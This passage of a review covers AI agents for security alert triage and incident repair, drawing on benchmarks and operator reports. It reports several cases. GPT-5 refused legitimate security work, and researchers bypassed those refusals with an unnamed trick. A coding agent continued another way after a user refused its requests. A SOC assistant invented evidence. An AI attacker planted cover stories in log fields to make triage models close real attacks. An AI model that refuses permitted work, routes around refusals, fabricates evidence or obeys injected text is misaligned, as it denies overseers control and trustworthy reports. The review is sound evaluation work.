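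### Agents that search for their own evidence

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) introduced a triage benchmark called ALERT-BENCH in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of company logs, which included a multi-stage attack, through a SIEM platform. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. An agent starts with a single alert. It can look up related alerts, follow a user or network address through the records, and count how often something has happened. It must then close or escalate the alert.

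The researchers tested five common designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Design | How the agent reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 51% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 54% |
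| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its verdict, then revises it | 70% |

The simplest design missed the fewest attacks and used less than a sixth as much text processing as the worst one.

One cause of the misses was how the agents treated searches that found nothing. The ReAct agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. A search can come back empty because nothing happened or because the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. A team auditing those closures would find that 937 of them, or 82%, were correct, but the other 211 made up more than a third of all missed attacks.

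Self-review made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. In most of its reversals, the agent had found no new evidence and had only reinterpreted what it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong verdicts but made 132 right ones wrong, and it raised the share of attacks missed from 46% to 70%.

The designs often missed different attacks. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all five. A team that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would catch 88% of the attacks, but analysts would have to read 27% of all alerts. Having an independent agent check an alert therefore seems more useful than having the same agent check it again.

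### A challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues built a system called AIDA on that idea. One agent searches the records and reaches a verdict. A second agent, the challenger, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or something important is missing. A third, the judge, decides the case or sends the first agent back for more evidence. The judge can escalate only if there are concrete signs of an attack, and can close the case only if there is a harmless explanation or the search was thorough enough to justify closing it.

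AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 230 alerts to people, or 18.4% of the total, and only 12 of those were harmless. This was close to the minimum needed to catch every attack alert, since 18% of all alerts came from the attack.

The debate between agents does not explain the low miss rate. The judge overruled the first agent 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert that the first agent wanted to escalate, so it never caught an attack that the first agent had missed. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. Adding the challenger and judge reduced false alarms from five to one but made each investigation more than five times as expensive.

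Much of the improvement probably came from the first agent's instructions, which state that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm and that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless. The researchers refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may also have helped.

The attack alerts also varied little, with 220 of the 225 coming from two rules that respond to web-server errors. Neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known in advance that the two rules would be so reliable, and on a real web server such errors often come from broken software. But an AI that beats the other agents on this sample may have learned little more than to escalate web scanning. AIDA caught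 only one of the five alerts from other stages of the attack. All 433 alerts about mail logins were harmless, so the benchmark cannot test whether an agent would recognize the thief in the payroll clerk's account.

AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms on a second recording with more varied attacks. The choice of model mattered more than the number of agents. With the same instructions and roles, a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert subset, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attacks. Gemma 4 31B caught all of them, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless. An organization that replaces its agent's model would therefore have to measure the error rate again.

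### Fewer false alarms and fewer attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) used more varied attacks and a newer model. It simulated a company of 200 people, with systems modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The simulation has 26 types of attack, including stolen sessions and insiders who misuse emergency access. Detection software combines weak signals into alerts. A language model then receives each alert with up to 25 log events and background facts such as the person's role and working hours.

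| | No model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Alerts closed, of 59 that showed the model an attack | None | 31 | 21 |
| Attacks left with no alert, of 39 detected | None | 17 | 12 |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between a third and a half of the alerts that contained evidence of an attack. Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models of December 2026, although Canale ran it with little reasoning time. Analysts would see about three false alarms a day instead of 33, so their work would seem to have improved greatly, and nothing in their queue would show that alerts about attacks had been closed.

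Attackers can also raise the error rate. Canale had an AI attacker write text into fields that an intruder controls, such as a program's file name or the stated reason for emergency access, and revise it after each verdict. Among cases the model had not already closed, this got Flash-Lite to close 56% within eight attempts and Gemini 4 to close 17% within four. Direct commands such as "classify as benign" rarely worked. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a file name indicating that the engineering team had authorized the program for an urgent fix. An analyst could check that claim by calling the team.

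Training a model on an organization's own alerts can help or hurt. Canale trained a small open model on labeled examples, and it wrongly closed 36% of alerts from types of attack left out of the training. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each answer, raised the figure to between 43% and 86% in six runs. Under the scoring rule, closing an alert earned a higher expected score than sending it to a person whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%, so the penalty for missing an attack was far too low. Canale considers this a plausible explanation for the increase but could not confirm it, and a heavier penalty for closing attacks had mixed results.

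Limiting the model's authority in advance worked better. In Canale's recommended system, alerts with a high risk score and certain severe signals go straight to analysts. The model may close the remaining alerts only if its stated confidence is at least 90%. In three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and left none of the other 25 attacks without an alert. In three further runs, it left four of 23 attacks without an alert.

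Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained attack events in the first three runs under this policy, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. An organization whose tools raise only one alert per attack would not have that protection.

Canale also compared automatic containment with human review in a simulation of 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and did 76 reviews a day. When the AI isolated whatever it confidently judged malicious and closed whatever it judged harmless, it contained 17, with a median time of 8.9 minutes and six reviews a day. Two of its 16 daily containment actions targeted harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an outage.

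The AI was about 20 minutes faster but contained 15 fewer attacks, presumably because it had closed many of the others as harmless. That problem comes from letting the AI close alerts and has little to do with letting it isolate machines. A SOC could let the AI isolate machines but not close alerts, which would keep much of the speed but require more reviews. Canale did not simulate that combination. The comparison also favors the human reviewer, who has a delay in the simulation but no stated error rate. Analysts in Microsoft's trial missed 17% of attacks when they worked alone.

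Two wrong actions in 16 is an error rate of 12.5%, compared with 5% in the earlier worked example. At the higher rate, an approval step for the easily reversed action would prevent about $2,500 of harm per proposal, up from $1,000, and cost about $2,610. Acting without approval would still be slightly cheaper, but the approval step would cover its cost if about 13% of the actions were wrong.

### Whole investigations

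Unlike triage, which requires one decision, a full investigation requires many, and later ones often depend on earlier ones. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 incidents taken from training exercises for junior analysts. Each incident comes with about nine questions, such as which machine the attacker scanned from and which file started the infection.

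Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident, but it answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved five. The models often missed several questions because one failure led to others. For example, when a model could not extract a malicious file from the network traffic, it got every question about that file wrong. Similarly, an agent that misidentifies the first infected machine could then propose containing the wrong one.

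The same study included a triage test in which the models did much better. GPT-5 recognized 52 of 55 attacks and raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts. The researchers gave the model a file with the relevant network traffic, whereas an agent in ALERT-BENCH has to find its own evidence. The two tests also used different models and attacks, but the gap is consistent with the finding that agents miss attacks much more often when their searches find nothing. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who selected the evidence.

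GPT-5 also refused some tasks because they appeared to break its usage rules. The researchers used a known trick to bypass the rules and get it to finish. A SOC should test for refusals before it relies on an agent at night, since a refusal during an attack has the same effect as a missed alert.

### Deciding whether to repair at all

Outage benchmarks measure whether an AI can diagnose or fix a broken service. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on AIOpsLab, a set of cloud-operations tasks. Its system, which separates an agent that may only read from one that may make changes, solved 66.3% of 86 tasks in at least one of five tries, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. An agent repairing a live database can't have five tries, so success on a single try is more relevant. On 63 of the tasks, a small model the researchers trained succeeded in 42.9% of single tries,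 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 41.3%.

At these success rates, an agent needs a way to decide when to leave a system alone. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose options include doing nothing, waiting for more evidence and calling a person. Its example is a payment service that has lost part of its network connection.

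The method first gives every possible repair three risk scores between 0 and 1, for its blast radius, how hard it would be to undo, and how uncertain the outcome is. Restarting the service might corrupt payments in progress, so it scores 0.59 for being hard to undo. The method then rejects any repair with any score above the limit, which is 0.55 in this case. This rules out the restart, even though the standard runbook recommends it.

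Third, the method ranks the remaining repairs by how well similar ones worked in past incidents. The top-ranked repair is to drain the connections, which means letting current requests finish without accepting new ones. Finally, the method compares the value of that repair with that of calling an engineer. A call is worth more when the service is important or the diagnosis is doubtful, and less when the on-call staff are already busy. In this case the method drains the connections, and the service recovers in 52 seconds.

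The method learns from records of past incidents. Its training maximizes expected repair success subject to

expected rate of false remediation ≤ ε

where a false remediation is a repair that fails or makes the incident worse, and ε is a limit that the operator chooses. Dai and colleagues tested it on a ticket-booking application with 41 services, into which they injected 11 kinds of fault.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediations | Sent to people |
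|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Same method, fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The method slightly exceeded the 10% limit. With a limit of 5%, the measured rate was 7.8%. An operator can use ε to make the system more or less cautious but, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, cannot rely on it as a guarantee.

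Most of the improvement over the runbook may come from acting less often. If the false remediation rate counts all decisions, including those sent to people, then sending a random 36.5% of the runbook's decisions to engineers would have lowered its rate from 18.3% to about 11.6%. The count of resolved incidents also includes those that people fixed after escalation. However, the method is better than other learned methods at selecting which decisions to escalate. When all of them sent about 34% of decisions to people, its false remediation rate was 11.4%, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the others.

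The method ties escalation to on-call load to address the queues described earlier, in which every request waits for a busy reviewer. It escalates 27.8% of decisions at 50% load but only 2.8% at 80% load. However, staff are busiest during a large outage, when a wrong repair may also do the most damage. The method then comes close to full automation because nobody is free, not because its actions have become safer. Dai and colleagues don't report harm rates at different loads, so it is unclear how much harm this causes. An operator could instead require the system to wait when no reviewer is available for a risky repair.

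### Rehearsing a repair

Another way to reduce harm is to try the repair somewhere else first. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, which starts from a diagnosis, a map of service dependencies, and recent measurements. A language model then proposes repairs from a list of five types, such as restarting a service or rolling back a configuration.

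GuardedAct rehearses each proposal in a simplified copy of the system, made of stand-ins that replay the last five minutes of measurements. It counts which services slow down or produce more errors and weights them by their traffic, which gives a predicted blast radius, B. It then calculates a score for how safely the system could undo the repair:

score = 1 − (B / B<sub>max</sub>)(1 − r)

Here B<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and r is a fixed rating of how easy that type of repair is to reverse. The rating is 0.90 for a configuration rollback and 0.10 for a restart. A repair with a score of at least 0.6 runs automatically, and a repair with a lower score goes to a person.

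In this formula, B can never exceed B<sub>max</sub>, so the score can never fall below r. A configuration rollback therefore always runs without review, however much damage the rehearsal predicts. The score also measures a repair's damage only relative to the other proposals. Even if every proposal would be disastrous, a restart that does 40% as much damage as the worst one scores 0.64 and runs. A fixed limit on the blast radius, like the one in Dai and colleagues' method, would prevent both problems.

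Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network, with five kinds of fault and 100 trials of each.

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Language model limited to five types of repair | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

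More than half of the reduction in harm came from limiting the model to five types of repair, a restriction that requires neither a reviewer nor a copy of the system. The rehearsal added about eight seconds per repair. Its benefit is hard to separate from that of human review, because 35% of the repairs went to human reviewers and the paper does not explain how the trials simulated those reviewers.

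When Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but the rate of recovery within five minutes fell from 94% to 65% and the share of repairs sent to people rose from 5% to 80%. The lower harm rate might be worth the slower recovery in a hospital, but probably not for a social network.

### Differences from live operations

Most of these results come from models that are no longer the strongest. The strongest models Jajodia and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cai and colleagues describe their model only as "GPT-4-level." Only Canale's study included one of the leading models of December 2026. Newer models would probably do better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully solved eight of Jajodia and colleagues' incidents and the older GPT-4o solved three. But stronger models can still miss attacks. Gemini 4 closed 21 of 59 alerts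 that showed it an attack.

The repair tests were easier than real outages. The researchers injected one fault at a time and knew its cause, whereas a real outage may involve several faults and a wrong first diagnosis. When Dai and colleagues replaced 30% of the diagnoses with random ones, false remediations rose from 11.2% to 15.1%. GuardedAct's tests assumed a correct diagnosis, and GuardedAct would still run a repair on the wrong service if the repair looked harmless in the copy. The copy also leaves out any dependency missing from the map. The test applications had no customers or irreplaceable data, so the harm rates don't show how much damage each error would do.

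Because the attacks in ALERT-BENCH are recorded, the intruder also cannot react to the investigation by deleting logs or switching to another account, and nothing happens to the company if the agent closes the wrong alert.

Attacks are also far more common in these tests than in practice. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts, and about 95% of its escalations in the benchmark were real attacks. If attacks were as rare as in the large SOC described earlier, fewer than 1% of its escalations would be real attacks.

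## Deployed systems and what their operators report

A company that runs an agent on its own systems has more at stake than a researcher who runs a benchmark, but usually knows less about the agent's mistakes, because a wrongly closed alert may never be discovered. Perhaps for that reason, operators who have published figures mostly report their agents' speed and the amount of work completed, and say far less about error rates. The deployments also differ in what the AI may do without human approval. Microsoft's network agents repair some faults on their own, while Amazon's agent investigates and an engineer decides on the response. An assistant in a university's SOC works much like Amazon's.

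### Promotion and demotion on Azure's network

Arun Malik, who works on the network behind Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) a system that divides the work on each incident among four agents. An intake agent classifies the fault and determines whether the system may handle it alone. A planning agent chooses a likely cause and a repair, and sets conditions for success and for giving up. An execution agent records the state of the device and makes the change. A verification agent then checks the device's health and monitors it for a while in case the fault returns.

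Before a repair runs, the system works out which services and customers a failed repair would affect. It also checks whether spare equipment can temporarily cover for the device and whether other work in progress could make the damage worse. If the predicted impact exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the repair and calls a person. If the health checks fail after a repair, the system restores the saved configuration without waiting for anyone.

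The agents' authority has five levels. At the first, they only suggest repairs. At the second, they need human approval before making a repair, and at the third, humans review repairs afterward. At the fourth, the agents handle approved categories of incident with full automation. At the fifth, they may also revise their own procedures.

To move up a level, an agent has to stay within set thresholds on five measures for a minimum period:

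- the share of incidents it resolves correctly without help
- the average time to a verified repair
- the share of its actions that were unnecessary or incorrect
- how often the system has to roll its actions back
- how often people override it

Rules called circuit breakers automatically demote an agent when its failures pass a limit. If an agent fails too often on one category of incident within a set time, it drops to a lower level of authority for that category only. If failures rise sharply across all categories, the whole system can fall back to only making suggestions. A pattern of human overrides also triggers a review and possibly a demotion.

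The override rate is the weakest of the five measures because it falls both when the agent improves and when reviewers stop reading. The other measures offer some protection, since a failed health check doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But once a category reaches full automation, nobody reviews individual actions, so few overrides remain to trigger a demotion. Health checks can still catch a repair that leaves a device broken, but may miss a needless restart of a healthy one.

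The system-wide circuit breaker also has a drawback. It returns every incident to the engineers at once, when something is already going wrong. If the company has meanwhile moved those engineers to other work, requests will queue as described earlier.

### What Azure's percentages cover

According to Malik, the system resolves more than 90% of incidents without human help when the type of fault is well understood. It acts needlessly in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions visibly affected customers. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), a companion paper by Malik, reports that the network had over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day when the project began. Over about 18 months, the average time to resolve an incident fell from 10.2 hours to five minutes for incidents that the agents resolved alone. The agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents alone, and the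 number of categories they could handle grew from 12 to 47 in six months.

The share of all incidents that the agents resolve alone depends on how many qualify. It would be about 10% if a tenth qualified and about 87% if nine-tenths did. Malik gives the number of categories but not the share of incidents that fall into them.

The improvement in speed is also hard to interpret. The 10.2 hours is an average for common incidents under the old arrangement, and may include time minor faults spent waiting for an engineer. The five minutes covers only the incidents that the agents finished, which were probably the easier ones. Agents that took only the quickest cases would show a large improvement even if they worked no faster than people on any given fault.

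The 5% figure counts only actions taken when none was needed, while the measure that governs promotion also counts incorrect actions. The figure would therefore exclude a case in which an agent correctly notices a fault but repairs the wrong device. Malik does not say who judged whether an action had been necessary.

Malik reports that autonomous actions caused no incidents in the two most serious classes. As with the audits described earlier, this is weak evidence without the number of actions, which neither paper gives. Even after 1,000 independent actions with no such incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. The papers also omit the promotion thresholds, the length of the trial periods and the override rate. Malik writes only that rollbacks followed a small percentage of attempts.

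Even so, the lack of visible harm is plausible, because the system is meant to act only where a mistake would do little harm. If a second router can carry the traffic, restarting the first one needlessly affects nobody. In the worked example, where the AI was also wrong 5% of the time, the approval gate was worth its cost only when a wrong action did more than about $113,000 of harm. A needless restart with a spare router in place does far less. This argument does not extend to a SOC that disables employees' accounts, because the payroll clerk has no second account to use.

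### Agents that investigate and people who decide

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, also uses Kiro to investigate outages. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a developer on the team describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when answers from one AI model began to stall partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity shortage, recommended a next step, and linked to the queries behind each claim. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and replied with a one-sentence instruction.

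The agent carries out about 250 investigations a month. Its accounts on Amazon's cloud can only read data, and only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity. It also drafts some repairs, which an engineer must review before they take effect. When the evidence is ambiguous, the system asks models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to look further. This should catch some of the errors that copies of a single model would all make.

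The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls. This shows that most of an investigation can go ahead without approval, but it does not measure safety, because a single command that changes something can do more harm than thousands of queries. A read-only agent can also cause harm through its advice. An engineer who wakes to a finished diagnosis, with the rival explanations already ruled out, has little left to work out. The laboratory studies described earlier found that people cope worst with an automation failure when the automation leaves them this little to do. Somarouthu acknowledges that the system has sometimes failed, but does not report how many of its diagnoses were right.

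One of Anthropic's own teams gives Claude slightly more authority. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude has become the first responder for the team, which maintains the systems that build and test new code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The most common fix is a code change that Claude drafts and the on-call engineer reviews and deploys. A separate agent, which runs with an engineer's own permissions, can act without approval. It releases a new feature to a small share of traffic, watches for problems, and increases or reduces that share. This is a favorable case for automation because the agent can reverse each step quickly and an early mistake affects few users.

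Claude also judges whether some alerts can wait until morning, which determines whether a person finds out about the problem that night. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always get an investigation right the first time, but gives no error rate for its diagnoses or for the alerts it holds back.

### Mistaking a symptom for the cause

The most critical account of Claude's work on incidents also comes from inside Anthropic. Alex Palcuie, an engineer whose job is to keep Claude running, spoke at QCon London in March 2026. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie was asked whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents and said no, pointing out that the company was still hiring people to do it.

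Palcuie finds Claude better than any person at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning errors. Claude traced them to a fault in the image-processing code, then noticed that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 registered in the same period, most of which had not yet sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug and investigated no further.

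Claude does much worse at explaining what the evidence means. As it writes an answer, its servers save their calculations on the text so far to avoid repeating them for each new word. If the servers lose these saved calculations, they must process many prompts again, and the number of requests on the graph roughly doubles just as errors appear. Each time Palcuie shows Claude such a graph, it blames a rise in demand and recommends adding servers, when the actual problem is the lost calculations. Palcuie has corrected this mistake six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions fixes this case, but Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others.

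An agent with the authority to act on that diagnosis would add servers while the real fault continued. An approval step would help only if the person on call recognized the mistake. Palcuie has seen this outage many times and rejects the diagnosis, but expects a new team member would accept it immediately. The share of wrong diagnoses caught could therefore vary widely from shift to shift, even with the same system.

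The reports Claude writes after an incident have a similar weakness. Palcuie finds that they are readable and about 80% complete, but name a single cause when there were several. Claude also lacks the history behind a system, such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. Staff now instruct Claude to flag uncertain points, and they treat the report as unofficial until a person has resolved them. Otherwise, a wrong explanation could enter the records that later investigations rely on.

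Kiro's agent avoided a similar mistake at least once. An alarm seemed to show that an entire model was short of capacity, but the agent matched each error to the server group that had handled it and found that 96.5% of them came from two groups. This is one success that Kiro's developers chose to publish, whereas Palcuie describes a recurring failure. The two teams also used different models and instructions, and stronger models have come out since March. Still, the contrast suggests that operators could test an agent on past outages in which the obvious explanation was wrong before letting it act on its diagnoses.

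### An assistant inside a working SOC

The best record of what people do with an agent's conclusions comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a study of a large university's SOC published in September 2026. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts for 14 months and built an assistant that investigates alerts and drafts the closing reports. It can query the SOC's systems but cannot change them. The paper compares the drafts with what six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets.

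| What the analyst kept from the draft | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The recommended action, including "do nothing" | 74 | 69% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |

Analysts often accepted the investigation but rejected its conclusion. On 34 tickets, they removed the recommended action and filed the report without one. They never added an action or chose a stronger one.

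Many of these changes reflect knowledge that the assistant did not have. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a rule that detects a service for making a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at a university often use such services, though the activity looks suspicious in isolation. An analyst with this local knowledge would stop unnecessary containment at an approval gate, but could also dismiss an intruder who used the same service.

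The verdicts that analysts didn't change are more worrying. The assistant judged 38 alerts harmless, and the study's counts imply that analysts closed all 38 as harmless. The researchers had no one check the tickets independently, and they acknowledge that the assistant's reasoning had influenced the analysts. The verdicts may all have been right, but the analysts' agreement is weak evidence that no attack got through. In Microsoft's trial, analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the AI had wrongly called harmless.

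The study contains some evidence that analysts read the assistant's work carefully. In one draft, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. An analyst asked where the address came from and discovered that the assistant had made it up. On 12 tickets, the assistant failed to identify the device or person involved, and analysts added the information by hand. Agents in the ALERT-BENCH tests often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing had happened, which is the kind of mistake a person can correct. However, analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

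Analysts wanted proof that the evidence in a draft was real before they trusted it. In the first four weeks, they used the assistant on only three tickets. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and use began to rise. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Screenshots protect against invented evidence better than against missing evidence, because they prove that a lookup happened and show what it returned, but not whether the assistant looked in the right place.

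Analysts also removed the assistant's expressions of doubt from 26 reports before filing them. Sometimes they knew enough to settle the question. But the filed reports are more confident than the ones the AI wrote, and anyone who audits those tickets later may be unable to tell what the added confidence was based on.

The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. The system logged how long tickets took with the assistant, but the analysts guessed how long manual work took.

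| Analyst | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate without it | Analyst's view of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes for a usual ticket | About 40% |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

The third analyst may have saved no time, depending on how many of the tickets were complex. The logged times include interruptions, so they may overstate the work. People can also badly misjudge how much time they save. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down even though the developers felt more productive.

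Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) describe a similar change of attitude in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. They spent six months in a multinational company's SOC building AI tools with the analysts, who moved from skepticism to regular use. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, and in each, the people measuring adoption had also built the tools. Both studies are good evidence that analysts will use an assistant that fits their work, but neither establishes how often the assistant's verdicts are right.

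### Who chose the incidents

| Deployment | What the AI may do alone | Main figure from the operator's records | Important figure missing | Who chose the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure network | Repair faults in approved categories | Resolved 96.6% of qualified incidents | Rate of incorrect repairs | The company approved the categories and an agent sorted incidents into them |
| Amazon Kiro | Investigate and post a diagnosis | 96.9% of tool calls only read data | Share of diagnoses that were right | Alarms started the investigations, but the author chose the examples |
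| Anthropic build systems | Investigate, hold back some alerts, adjust the release of features | First analysis after a median of 14 minutes | Share of diagnoses and held alerts that were right | Alerts and staff opened the incidents, but the author chose the examples |
| University SOC | Investigate and draft a report | Analysts kept 67% of verdicts | Share of verdicts that were right | Analysts chose which tickets to give it |

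The selection of incidents probably makes all of these systems look better than they would on a random sample. Azure's percentage leaves out the faults the company considered unsuitable, and the university's analysts may have kept unusual tickets for themselves. Limiting an agent to selected incidents is a sensible way to introduce it, but an organization that gives an agent its whole queue should expect a figure lower than the reported 96.6%.

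Most of these accounts also come from people with an interest in the results. Kiro and Anthropic's build team are promoting products that their companies sell, and Malik works for the company that runs the system he describes. Palcuie's talk is a partial exception, since an employee gains little by saying publicly that the company's main product keeps making the same mistake. None of these operators compared its agent's results with and without human approval on similar incidents. Microsoft may have the data to do this, because Azure's system once required people to approve each repair. Malik reports that the system's recommendations were 94% accurate at that stage, but doesn't say how many of the other 6% the engineers stopped.

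### What security analysts want

Analysts may not want to share decisions with a machine. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about how to divide tasks at two stages of incident response. The analysts favored work done entirely by people or entirely by machines, and had little desire for arrangements in between, which would include approval gates and veto windows.

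The survey measured preferences, which may be a poor guide to what works. A plausible reason for the result is that an approver is responsible for a decision without having done the investigation. If so, making analysts approve more of an AI's actions could make their work worse as well as slower. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually to make analysts more likely to accept it.

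Interviews suggest more interest in help from AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, August 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC workers from 17 organizations, all of whom had used language models. Most wanted AI to assist them and a person to make the final decision. This may not contradict the survey, because an analyst who lets an AI write reports and look up records but reaches every verdict personally could describe the work as entirely human. The results may also differ because the interviews took place later and included only people who already used the technology.

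The participants disagreed about automated response. One analyst considered it too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Security chiefs tended to see automation as unavoidable given the number of alerts. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, was already using a language model for "impossible traveler" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places in quick succession. The payroll clerk's case could easily produce such an alert. Thurner and colleagues do not report how often that system is wrong.

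The case for automatic locking depends on whether the account's owner can wait until morning. Most office staff can wait at 2 a.m., but a doctor on a night shift or the administrator who would have to unlock the account cannot. The two analysts may have been thinking of different accounts. If so, a rule based on the account's blast radius could satisfy both.

The researchers gave participants a list of risks to rate. Over-reliance on AI received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let real attacks through. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the AI's output. A SOC manager predicted that staff would skip one review because the tool had been working well, then skip more, until the AI was making decisions that nobody had chosen to give it. This prediction matches the way that after-the-fact review can turn into full automation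 without a change of settings.

Many participants wanted the AI to lean toward false positives so that people could make the final check. This works if the AI only raises alerts, although it gives tired reviewers more to read. If the AI can also isolate machines, it would disconnect more healthy ones. An organization would need one threshold for asking a person to look and a higher one for letting the AI act.

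### How software practitioners grant permission

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, is about coding agents, but the decisions it covers resemble those in an approval gate. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits.

| What respondents reported | Share |
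|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely | 76.6% |

These figures are self-assessments. Testers in the Anthropic trial refused the planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. They were a different group from the survey respondents, so the gap does not prove that the respondents exaggerated. Still, an organization can't use a survey of its reviewers to estimate how often they catch dangerous commands.

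Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read access than other kinds of access, but 61.7% would never let it see sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. A security agent often needs both. In the clerk's case, it has to look at the settings of a private mailbox to investigate, and disable someone else's account to contain the attack. A SOC that adopts such an agent has therefore granted access that many of these practitioners would refuse, and has to limit the damage in other ways, such as by restricting which accounts the agent can disable.

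A refusal may also fail to stop the agent. One participant turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The participant could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Agents are often designed to look for alternatives, which is useful when a person objects only to one command. But in a SOC, an analyst who refuses to let an agent isolate a hospital server probably also objects to blocking all of its network traffic. An approval gate would need to let the analyst reject the outcome as well as the command.

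### Evidence of skill loss

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose the skills they no longer use comes up in many of these accounts. Palcuie worries that engineers who approve Claude's fixes learn nothing from them, and that junior staff will miss the easy incidents that used to prepare them for hard ones. An analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared the problem to how few people can still read a paper map. Malik lists skill loss among the concerns that make engineers resist autonomous systems but, like the others, gives no measurement of it.

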